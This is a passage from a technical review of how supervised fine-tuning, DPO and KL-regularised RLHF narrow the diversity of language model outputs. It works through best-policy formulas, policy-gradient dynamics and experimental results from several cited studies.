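Karouzos and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from the data, since examples from two teachers cover a narrower range than examples from many. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, by Schaffelder and Gatt, supports this explanation with evidence that fine-tuning on text from several models, instead of one, can reduce the loss of variety. But the Olmo comparison changed more than the number of teachers. The Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of using software tools. In addition, any further training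 might restore some variety to a model that has already lost it.

The same caution applies to DPO, which removed 23 points from Instruct and only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues argue that Think had little variety left to lose. When a model's answers are nearly identical, the chosen and rejected responses in DPO are also close together, so training on them changes the model little. Instruct entered DPO with more variety and lost much of it. Both models ended with almost the same variety, so the broader SFT data affected the timing of the loss more than its final size.

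Writing out its reasoning might also have pushed Think towards one answer. To test this, the researchers made all three Think models skip the reasoning. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 32 on HumanEval, a programming test. The answers became no more varied on nearly all tasks, though stories became slightly more varied. The narrowing was therefore already part of the trained models and did not depend on the reasoning they wrote each time.

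The small average loss of diversity from reinforcement learning in the table is weak evidence about RLHF. Olmo's reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, whereas Kirk and colleagues used a reward model trained on human comparisons and kept the penalty. An automatic check gives every correct solution the same score, while a reward model can score one good summary above another. Losses also varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level, the largest loss at any stage after SFT.

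RL-Zero also kept its variety partly because it changed less. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Its stories were about as varied as the base model's, but a language model acting as judge rated them no better. The same judge preferred the stories of Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the number of effectively different stories out of 16 had fallen from about 6.9 to about 2.6.

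### Errors removed and good answers lost

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured the loss among correct answers alone, on six tasks.

| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable format rules (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57–64% |
| Basic programming problems (MBPP) | 38% |
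| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

For programming, most of the apparent loss of diversity therefore came from removing wrong answers. But Think's correct solutions were still more alike than the base model's on a measure that compares program structure. General-purpose embeddings may miss such differences because two programs for the same problem have much the same purpose.

The lost alternatives matter when people sample a model several times and take the most frequent answer, a common method called voting. With 16 answers per question, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, but Think had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time. The comparison is fairer on algebra problems, where Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model both solved about 49% at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers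 were twice as varied, and voting improved its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

Lost alternatives can also be detected with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT on reasoning tasks raised pass@1 while pass@k fell quickly, and that reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. The models became more reliable on problems they could usually solve, but less likely to solve the others in repeated attempts.

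For open-ended questions, a fall in measured diversity can overstate what a user has lost. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) re-examined earlier reports of less varied answers. They concluded that most of the drop came from tuned models leaving out irrelevant or unhelpful material and giving longer answers that combined points from several of the base model's answers. If a base model names a different cause of a war in each of five answers, and a tuned model names all five causes every time, the tuned model's answers are more alike, but each one tells the reader more. This explanation suits factual questions better than stories or jokes, since a single story cannot contain all the stories the model might have told.

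### When models vary too much

Comparisons with a base model also leave open how much variety a model ought to have. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, used people's answers as the standard. Their measure is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which they call the *collision probability*. For a distribution $p$ over possible answers $a$, it is

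$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

If 60% of people answer yes to a survey question and 40% answer no, two people give the same answer with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.82. Dividing the model's probability by the human one gives a ratio, $R$, of about 1.6. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers vary less than people's, and a ratio below 1 means that they vary more, which the researchers call *over-dispersion*.

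Four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, answered questions from three large opinion surveys in the role of a member of a given demographic group. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the smaller Qwen model's was close to 1.

On programming problems, the researchers found that the Gemma models' programs varied less in structure than programs people had submitted, while both Qwen models' programs varied more. Instruction tuning therefore does not always leave a model less varied than people. However, the human programs had all passed their tests, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may consist of the kind of mistakes that Karouzos and colleagues separated out.

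Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios between 0.9 and 1.1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on enough human-written programs also moved both the overly uniform and the overly varied models towards the human level. Fine-tuning on less data could make the results worse. On one survey, the smaller Qwen model's ratio rose to 2.22 before falling back.

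Their mathematics shows why the direction is not fixed. Let $p$ be the human distribution over the next token and $q$ the distribution a model learns from a limited sample. If the training were repeated many times with new samples, $q$ would vary, and its average would differ from $p$ by some error $b$. The expected ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\mathrm{Var}(q) + \lVert b \rVert^2 + 2\,p \cdot b\Big]$$

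The first two terms in the brackets, the variation between training runs and the squared average error, can only raise the ratio. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to common human answers, and if it outweighs the other two, the model is over-dispersed. In experiments with small models trained on artificial languages, where the researchers knew the true probabilities, gaps appeared in both directions.

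They also proved a limit on the gap:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

As a model fits human answers more closely, the variety of its answers must approach the variety of the human ones. Supervised fine-tuning therefore does not inherently narrow a model if its examples represent the variety that developers want. In practice, the examples often come from a few models or from writers following the same guidelines, so a model that imitates them accurately reproduces their narrower range.

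### Losing the other side of a disagreement

None of these measurements account for the fact that a user can easily ask for a different kind of answer. Little is lost if a model that recommends a detailed travel plan by default can still argue for a spontaneous trip on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model on one side of a disagreement also weakens its ability to argue for the other side when asked.

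The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values. One question is whether to fix a travel itinerary in advance, and others concern conflicts between personal choice and duties to a group. The researchers trained copies of a model to favour each side of six such value differences, then tested them on questions they had not seen in training, including all those about work and family. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF with a learned reward model to Llama 3.1.

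Every training method moved the models' default answers towards the trained side. Under SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all the new questions after a small part of the first pass through the data. The researchers call this *default collapse*. It also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although they were trained only on multiple-choice questions.

With more training, the models also lost *steerability*, the ability to answer from a particular point of view when instructed to. At first, they could usually take either side on request. Later, they chose the trained side even when the prompt described the opposing principle and told them to follow it. They lost this ability more slowly in written answers. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it, though they became less able to do so with further training.

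A model might fail to take the other side because it refuses to, or because it can no longer tell which answer belongs to that side. To distinguish the two, Dierking and colleagues described a point of view and asked models which answer expressed it. The models' ability to recognize the answer declined at about the same rate as their steerability. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too, and refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

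The researchers then trained the most affected Llama models on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% within a small number of updates, while the models' default answers mostly stayed on the side they had been trained to take. The quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the knowledge hard to use but had not erased it. However, the recognition and steering prompts were worded similarly, so the models may partly have learned how to respond to prompts of that form.

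In both RLHF and DPO, steerability fell further when the pull toward the reference model was weaker. This fits the purpose of the KL penalty, which is to keep the model close to the reference model, better than Kirk and colleagues' result does. One possible reason for the difference is that Dierking and colleagues did not sample responses during RLHF. With only two possible answers, they could calculate the expected reward and the penalty exactly, so their runs test the RLHF objective without most of the noise of ordinary reinforcement learning.

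The researchers trained the models on complete answer sentences but calculated the multiple-choice scores by comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B. In most of the RLHF setups, the two letters together ended up with less than 40% of the probability, so the scores compare responses that the models had become unlikely to give. They also ran each setup only once, and training on a single side of one value is more extreme than anything a company would do on purpose. The experiment shows that narrow training can damage steerability, but it doesn't measure how much of this damage is present in released assistants. Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy, stance-distribution matching, which sets a target for how often each view should appear.

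### Comparing SFT, DPO and RLHF

There is strong evidence that SFT can remove a large share of a model's variety, and that the amount depends on the examples. SFT reduced variety in Olmo's Think model to 38% of the base level but brought it back up to 62% in the Instruct model, so the loss shouldn't be blamed on SFT in general.

DPO usually narrows answers further, and the size of the drop depends on how much variety remains. In the Olmo models, though, it slightly raised diversity on a few maths and code tasks. The two routes in those models also used different preference data, so the results do not isolate the effect of the method.

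The clearest evidence on RLHF with a learned reward model is still Kirk and colleagues' finding that summaries of the same text became less diverse. Their OPT models appear to lose far more diversity than Olmo does from reinforcement learning, but the two sets of runs differ in reward, penalty, task, model and starting point. None of these studies both tracks a model from its base version through SFT and then RLHF with a learned reward and checks which of the lost answers were good, so the share of the loss due to human preferences remains uncertain.

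Another gap is that most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues) reports that SFT reduces variety in meaning more in larger models. In the OPT runs, by contrast, the loss of variety across inputs after RLHF disappeared at the largest size. Results from small models may therefore understate or overstate the effect in the largest ones, depending on the stage and the measure.

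These experiments also provide little evidence on whether answers became more typical or more cautious. Only Janiak and colleagues measured refusals alongside diversity. Their SFT model gave unsafe answers to 17% to 91% of harmful requests, depending on the test set, compared with 2% to 13% for their DPO model. False refusals stayed at about 5% or less for all the preference-trained models, even though most of them had lost variety. But the team had limited how far PPO could move from the reference model, because false refusals rose steeply once the KL divergence passed 6.

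## What the training objective asks for

RLHF with a KL penalty has exactly one best policy, given by a short formula, so it is possible to calculate how varied a perfectly trained model would be. This calculation can help determine whether models lost variety because training went wrong or because it worked as intended, which the controlled runs cannot show.

### The best possible policy

Both parts of the objective, the expected reward and the KL penalty, are averages over responses drawn from the policy, so they combine into one:

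$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first two terms equal β times the logarithm of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Dividing this product by $Z$, its sum over all possible responses, gives a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

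The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula, which was already well known, to explain the loss of variety. It treats RLHF as an attempt to match a target distribution. The reward, the reference model and β determine that target before training starts, and the target itself may have little variety.

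Suppose the reference model produces each of the four coffee jokes 25% of the time, and their rewards are 3, 1, 1 and −1. With β at 2, the best policy produces the top joke 53% of the time, and the effective number of jokes falls from 4 to 3.2. With β at 1, the top joke's share is 78% and the effective number is 2.1. With β at 0.5, the share is 96% and the effective number is 1.2.

Only the ratio of reward to β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so values of β from two projects are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale.

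### Small gaps in reward

Dividing the probabilities of two responses under the best policy cancels $Z$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model tells a pun half the time and a dry one-liner the other half, and the pun's reward is higher by 0.1. With β at 0.05, the exponent is 2, which makes the pun 7.4 times as likely as the one-liner, or about 88% to 12%. With β at 0.01, the exponent is 10, and the one-liner appears about once in 22,000 draws. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the pun is more than $10^{43}$ times as likely.

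Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of raters choose the pun. If the two jokes start out equally likely, the best policy's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, so the policy reproduces the raters' split only when β is 1. When β is 0.1, a 60–40 split among raters becomes 98–2 in the policy.

The same arithmetic applies to caution. If 55% of raters prefer the more hedged of two equally likely replies, the best policy with β at 0.05 hedges 98% of the time. A model can therefore hedge almost always even when its raters only slightly favored hedging.

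Raising β preserves variety but also makes poor outputs more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a toy policy that chose among 100 tokens. With a small β, it settled on the token with the highest reward. With a large β, it spread its choices more widely among the good tokens, though still unevenly, and chose poor ones more often.

### Equal rewards and unequal starts

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, and the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them. If the reference model produces the pun 90% of the time and the one-liner 10%, the split stays at 90–10 whatever β is.

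Such ties are rare with a reward model but normal with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer usually scores 1 and every wrong answer 0. Suppose a reference model solves a maths problem with algebra 45% of the time, solves it with a diagram 5% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. With β at 0.1, the best policy uses algebra 90% of the time and a diagram 10%, and almost never makes a mistake. Both methods have doubled their share, but algebra is still nine times as common. Lowering β further removes the few remaining errors but doesn't change that ratio.

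GX-Chen and colleagues call it collapse when equally rewarded responses have very unequal probabilities, because they define a varied policy as one that gives all high-reward responses a high probability. "Collapse" is a strong word here, since the best policy keeps all the variety that the reference model had among its correct answers. The result matters more if supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed the reference model's answers, because nothing in the objective rewards widening them again.

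When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, two responses end up equally likely only if

$$r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose the model starts out producing the pun 90% of the time and the one-liner 10%, but the one-liner's reward is 0.1 higher. With β at 0.1, the best policy still produces the pun 77% of the time. The two jokes are equally likely at a β of about 0.046, and at 0.01 the one-liner's probability is more than 99.9%. Lowering β therefore moves the policy from mostly one joke to mostly the other, and it produces both often only at values in between. For a simulation with two good responses, GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that the more likely response would change at a β of 0.132, and it did change between 0.15 and 0.10.

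Each pair of responses has its own balancing value of β, so no single value can balance them all. GX-Chen and colleagues instead propose MARA, which raises the rewards of good responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

Some developers also add an entropy bonus with weight η. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\, e^{r/(\beta+\eta)}$. The bonus reduces the reference model's imbalance. If η equals β, two answers with equal reward that start at 90–10 end at 75–25. But differences in reward still have an exponential effect, which is large when both weights are small.

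### Reversing the direction of the penalty

Researchers call the usual penalty the *reverse* KL divergence. Swapping the two models in the comparison gives the *forward* KL divergence. According to a common rule of thumb, a distribution fitted with reverse KL concentrates on one peak of the target, while one fitted with forward KL covers all the peaks. If this were also true of RLHF, developers could preserve variety by using the forward KL penalty instead.

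GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the rule does not carry over. It describes distributions too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks under either divergence. What the swap does change is the target, which becomes

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)}$$

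Here Λ is a number larger than every reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives a formula of the same form. Two responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so if their probabilities start at a 90–10 ratio, they again stay at that ratio.

The formulas differ more when the rewards are unequal. In the earlier example, two jokes start at 50% each. The table shows the one-liner's share under the best policy when the pun's reward is 0.1 higher.

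| β | Reverse KL (usual) | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 5% |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.5% |

The choice of penalty matters, because when β is small, forward KL shifts probability toward higher-reward responses much less sharply than reverse KL does. But a slightly preferred response still comes to dominate as β falls, and forward KL doesn't correct an imbalance between responses with equal reward.

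*Beyond Mode Collapse* takes the opposing view that reverse KL causes the narrowing seen with GRPO, because it reinforces the first successful response that training finds. Its remedy builds a new target from a group of sampled responses and fits the policy to that target using an approximation of forward KL, rather than using forward KL as a penalty for leaving the reference model. The remedy could therefore work even if replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward KL one does not. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximising reward with a forward KL penalty is not, in general, the same as fitting the policy to any fixed target by forward KL.

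### When a majority view takes over

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a reward model that captures raters' preferences perfectly. If 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% the other, and training has no KL penalty, the best policy always gives the response the majority prefers. With a KL penalty, it no longer always gives that response, but its choices also reflect the reference model's biases. When the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the best policy's odds of giving one response over the other are the raters' odds of preferring it multiplied by the reference model's odds of giving it.

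Xiao and colleagues imagine that 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, but a model chooses apples 90% of the time. A reference model that chooses apples 79% of the time would produce this result. In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the model almost never gives the answer the minority prefers. If the reference model gives one of two responses 99% of the time and 60% of raters prefer that response, the best policy gives it 99.3% of the time. Even if 60% of raters preferred the other response, the best policy would still give the first one 98.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also show that other penalties from the same family, the f-divergences, do not remove the bias, because the reference model's probabilities remain in the formula.

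To see how often such imbalances occur, they drew two responses to each prompt from versions of Llama 2 and OPT. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were often much closer to even. They suspect length is partly responsible, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one.

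This makes the finding weak evidence about opinions, since one string can be far less likely than another without any point of view having disappeared. Suppose a model recommends tea half the time, always in the same sentence, and coffee the other half, in 100 equally likely sentences. Each coffee sentence is then one-hundredth as likely as the tea sentence, although the model recommends the two drinks equally often.

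Xiao and colleagues then asked which penalty or bonus would make the best policy match the raters' preferences exactly. They wrote the unknown term as a function $R(\pi)$ of a response's probability. At the optimum, $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for every response. Matching the raters requires $r$ to equal $\log \pi$ plus a constant. Apart from terms that do not affect the optimum, only $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$ meets both conditions, which gives the objective

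$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average of $-\log \pi$ is the policy's entropy, so the remedy is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no reference model. The policy then preserves a 51–49 split among raters. Xiao and colleagues want this only for questions of opinion or taste, since a model should not give a wrong answer 20% of the time just because 20% of raters preferred it.

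The proof assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, that training finds the optimum and that the reward is right for every possible text. The last assumption fails badly in practice. Nearly all strings of tokens are meaningless, and even if each has a low reward, there are so many that their total probability can exceed that of the good responses. With one good joke at a reward of 3 and 1,000 nonsense strings at −1, the matching policy produces the joke only 5% of the time.

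The smaller model that Xiao and colleagues trained this way, OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, wrote unreadable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the tokens are on average, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. In a revised version, they applied the entropy bonus only to responses to which the reference model assigns enough probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. The matching result is mainly of theoretical value. It shows that the usual objective does not train a model to reproduce the raters' range of preferences, even when the reward model has learned that range perfectly.

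### Whether a KL penalty prevents collapse

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), however, give a proof in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them. To keep the first model's mistakes varied, they add both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus.

Their proof uses the same formula for the best policy, in which $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is multiplied by an exponential, which is always above zero. So if the reference model gives every response some probability, the best policy does too, and Juneja and colleagues conclude that the model cannot collapse onto one response or a few.

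The proof by Juneja and colleagues and the ratio argument by GX-Chen and colleagues are both correct, but they use different meanings of collapse. The proof rules out a probability of exactly zero, while the ratio argument concerns whether each good response is likely enough to appear.

The two jokes with a reward gap of 0.1 show how much these standards differ. With β at 0.05, 16 draws have an 87% chance of including the one-liner. With β at 0.01, the chance is about 0.07%. With β at 0.001, a billion draws every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have produced it, yet its probability is still above zero.

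Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the maximising of expected reward. The KL penalty only opposes that pressure, so the outcome depends on how developers set β. The penalty guarantees noticeable variety only when β is large enough relative to the gaps in reward between responses.

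### From the best policy to a trained one

All of these results describe the policy that perfect training would produce. A run that stops early may still be close to the reference model and keep much more variety than that policy would. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias they describe, but argue that it cannot remove the bias while the target itself is biased. Juneja and colleagues caution that gradient-based training may not find a solution even when one exists among all possible policies.

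According to *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, the formula for the target holds only when training includes the KL penalty. Without it, as in many runs with verifiable rewards, every policy that gives only correct answers earns the same maximum score, whether it uses one method or many. The objective then has no single best policy, so the training process determines how much variety remains.

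Even when the objective includes a KL penalty, the code may not implement it as written. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines common ways of estimating KL divergence from sampled responses. An estimate can be right on average and still push the policy's parameters in the wrong direction. When developers put the simplest estimate directly into the training loss, its average effect on the parameters is zero. The version that GRPO made popular also gives a biased update. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have used forward KL by accident.

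*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), the conference version of the paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, attributes the collapse to the objective, whichever algorithm developers use. One of the paper's experiments suggests that the objective is only part of the explanation. The team trained a small Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either answer. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Since the rewards were tied, the best policy under the objective would have kept the base model's ratio between the two numbers. Unless the base model almost never said 2, training must have removed variety that the objective would have preserved. The drop in variety that Kirk and colleagues saw at larger β also suggests that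 the objective is not the only cause.

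## How policy-gradient updates settle on one answer

Training can remove variety that the objective would preserve. This apparently happened in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs, where two numbers earned equal reward. One reason is that policy-gradient methods update a model using only the responses it samples, so its most frequent answers have the most influence on the next update.

### Why the commoner answer gains more

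A language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for each option and turns the logits into probabilities with the *softmax* formula. To keep the mathematics simple, suppose that the options are whole answers and that each has its own logit $z_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The expected reward is $J = \sum_k p_k r_k$. A small increase in $z_i$ raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1 - p_i)$ and lowers every other probability $p_k$ at the rate $p_i p_k$. Adding up the effects on the expected reward gives

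$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i r_i - p_i \sum_k p_k r_k = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The bracket is the answer's advantage, so the update to each logit is the answer's probability times its advantage. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the same formula for tasks with many steps. Sinha, Elango and Liu, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, use it to explain why training favours one of several equally good answers. The probability appears in the formula because an answer earns credit only when the policy draws it.

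Suppose a policy answers the coffee request with a pun 50% of the time, a dry one-liner 30% of the time and a failed joke 20% of the time. The pun and the one-liner each get a reward of 1 and the failed joke gets 0, so the average reward is 0.8.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Update signal | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pun | 0.50 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
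| One-liner | 0.30 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Failed joke | 0.20 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.16 | 0.16 |

The last column assumes a step size of 1. Both good jokes become more likely, but the pun gains more, and its odds relative to the one-liner rise from 1.67 to 1.73. The pun starts the next step further ahead, so the ratio of its signal to the one-liner's also grows.

If training follows this gradient in very small steps, the one-liner's probability soon peaks and then falls. When failed jokes make up 1% of answers, the policy produces the pun 78% of the time and the one-liner 21%. When failures reach 0.1%, the split is about 90 to 10. For any two answers with equal rewards, this update keeps $e^{-z_1} - e^{-z_2}$ constant, so the pun's logit can grow without limit while the one-liner's levels off, and the pun's probability approaches 100%.

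The same reasoning applies to caution. A reward model may score a hedged reply and a direct one equally after supervised fine-tuning has made the hedged reply more likely. If so, the policy-gradient update widens the gap in probability between them as long as the policy still produces some lower-scoring replies.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

If every answer the policy might give earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, and so is the exact gradient, however uneven the probabilities are. Only sampling noise can then move the policy. The pun pulls ahead in the example only because failed jokes lower the average reward. This counts against the claim by Sinha and colleagues that collapse is inevitable when training maximises expected reward, whatever the exploration method or optimisation algorithm, and that it does not depend on any difference in reward.

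The loss of variety is also slower than they suggest. Late in training, the ratio of puns to one-liners grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The update signals for both kinds of joke shrink as the failures disappear, because the good jokes are then barely better than average. The ratio would grow exponentially, as they describe, if the difference between the two signals stayed constant. If GRPO happens to draw a group in which every joke is good, the rewards are all equal and that group doesn't change the model.

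The result also depends on the algorithm. *Natural policy gradient* rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities, which cancels the factor $p_i$ for a softmax policy. The logits in the example would then move by 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, giving probabilities of about 57%, 34% and 8%. The ratio of the pun's probability to the one-liner's would stay at exactly five to three. Language model training matches neither rule precisely, because the answers share parameters and the optimiser applies its own rescaling to the updates.

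A KL penalty changes the end point, because the best policy then keeps the reference model's ratio between tied answers. For example, if the reference model is the starting policy in the table, β is 0.1, and training has overshot to 78% puns, 21% one-liners and 1% failures, the exact update would lower the pun's logit and raise the one-liner's. Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds with a KL penalty as long as the objective remains expected reward, but adding the penalty changes the objective. In a summary of their claims, they say more mildly that these updates contribute to collapse.

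In practice, the penalty may fail to pull a policy back because training estimates it from sampled answers. If the policy tells the pun 99% of the time and the one-liner 1%, a group of 16 samples contains only puns about 85% of the time. Some code adds the penalty to the reward and then subtracts the group's average. When every sample is the same pun, the penalty is the same for each, so the subtraction removes it and nothing pushes the policy back towards the one-liner. This may be part of why GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on one number despite the penalty.

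Sinha and colleagues also tested their argument on a grid where an agent moves to one of two equally rewarded goals. There are 35 paths to one goal and 7 to the other. An agent trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training but ended up going to the one with more paths nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. Their remedy, IPS-GRPO, divides each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, and it kept the agent reaching both goals about equally often. The experiment resembles a common situation in language, where one idea has many acceptable wordings and another has few. The idea with more wordings starts out more common and gains more from each round of training, even if every response earns the same reward.

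Reward models rarely produce exact ties, but *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines what happens close to one. Without a penalty or an entropy bonus, a tiny change in the reward, such as a small deduction for length, makes one of the tied answers the only best choice, and the best policy jumps to it. Xu proves that an entropy bonus removes these jumps, so that small changes in reward produce small changes in behaviour. However, a training run may never reach the new best policy, especially if the newly favoured answer was rare to begin with.

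### Local optima, plateaus and answers that never appear

In the simple setting above, training cannot get stuck in a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change can improve although a better one exists elsewhere. Local optima therefore cannot explain the loss of variety there, though people often cite them. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that if each answer has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient, the policy always approaches the highest possible reward, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. When several answers tie for best, the result covers only their combined probability. It guarantees that the probability of the failed jokes approaches zero, but it does not guarantee the one-liner any minimum probability.

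Even when the policy is guaranteed to reach the best answer eventually, getting there can take a long time. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient updates on three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to the best answer within 100 updates. When they were 1%, 5% and 94%, it moved towards the second-best answer instead and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

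The update formula explains the detour. At the second start, the best answer has the larger advantage, but its signal is only 0.009, compared with 0.038 for the second-best answer, which is five times as common. Once the second-best answer dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9, so that answer's advantage is almost zero while the best answer's is still about 0.1. The best answer then becomes more common, but very slowly because it is rare. This example contradicts Sinha and colleagues' description of a point of no return, after which an early leader cannot lose. Their description holds only when the answers have equal rewards.

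A *plateau* is a long stretch of training with hardly any progress. The gradient still points towards something better, but it is so small that a run of normal length may end before anything changes. Softmax policies are prone to plateaus because their gradient is close to zero when they are almost certain of one choice. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) say in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that the usual methods need many updates to recover once a policy has concentrated on worse answers. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), a study of learning from recorded choices, proves that a plateau can last for a number of steps proportional to the number of options, and a language model has tens of thousands of options for each token.

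The same study shows that true local optima can also exist. If options share features, so that making one more likely also affects others, the number of local optima can grow exponentially with the number of options. All of a language model's answers share parameters, so Mei and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to it. But proving that some problems have many local optima doesn't show that RLHF runs get stuck in them, and a run that has stopped improving looks much the same whether it has reached a local optimum or a plateau.

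Training may also never sample a good answer. Suppose a policy gives an excellent joke with probability 1 in 10,000. If training returns to the prompt 100 times and draws 16 responses each time, there is an 85% chance that the joke never appears. The exact gradient would raise the joke's probability slightly, but the sampled updates lower it whenever they raise the probability of another joke. Training the same policy for longer helps little if the joke becomes rarer along the way.

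Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show that learning depends heavily on the *baseline*, the number that training subtracts from each reward to get the advantage. When the baseline is low, almost every advantage is positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happened to draw. When it is high, almost every advantage is negative, and the policy shifts toward other options. The baseline does not change the average update, so this effect does not appear in the exact gradient.

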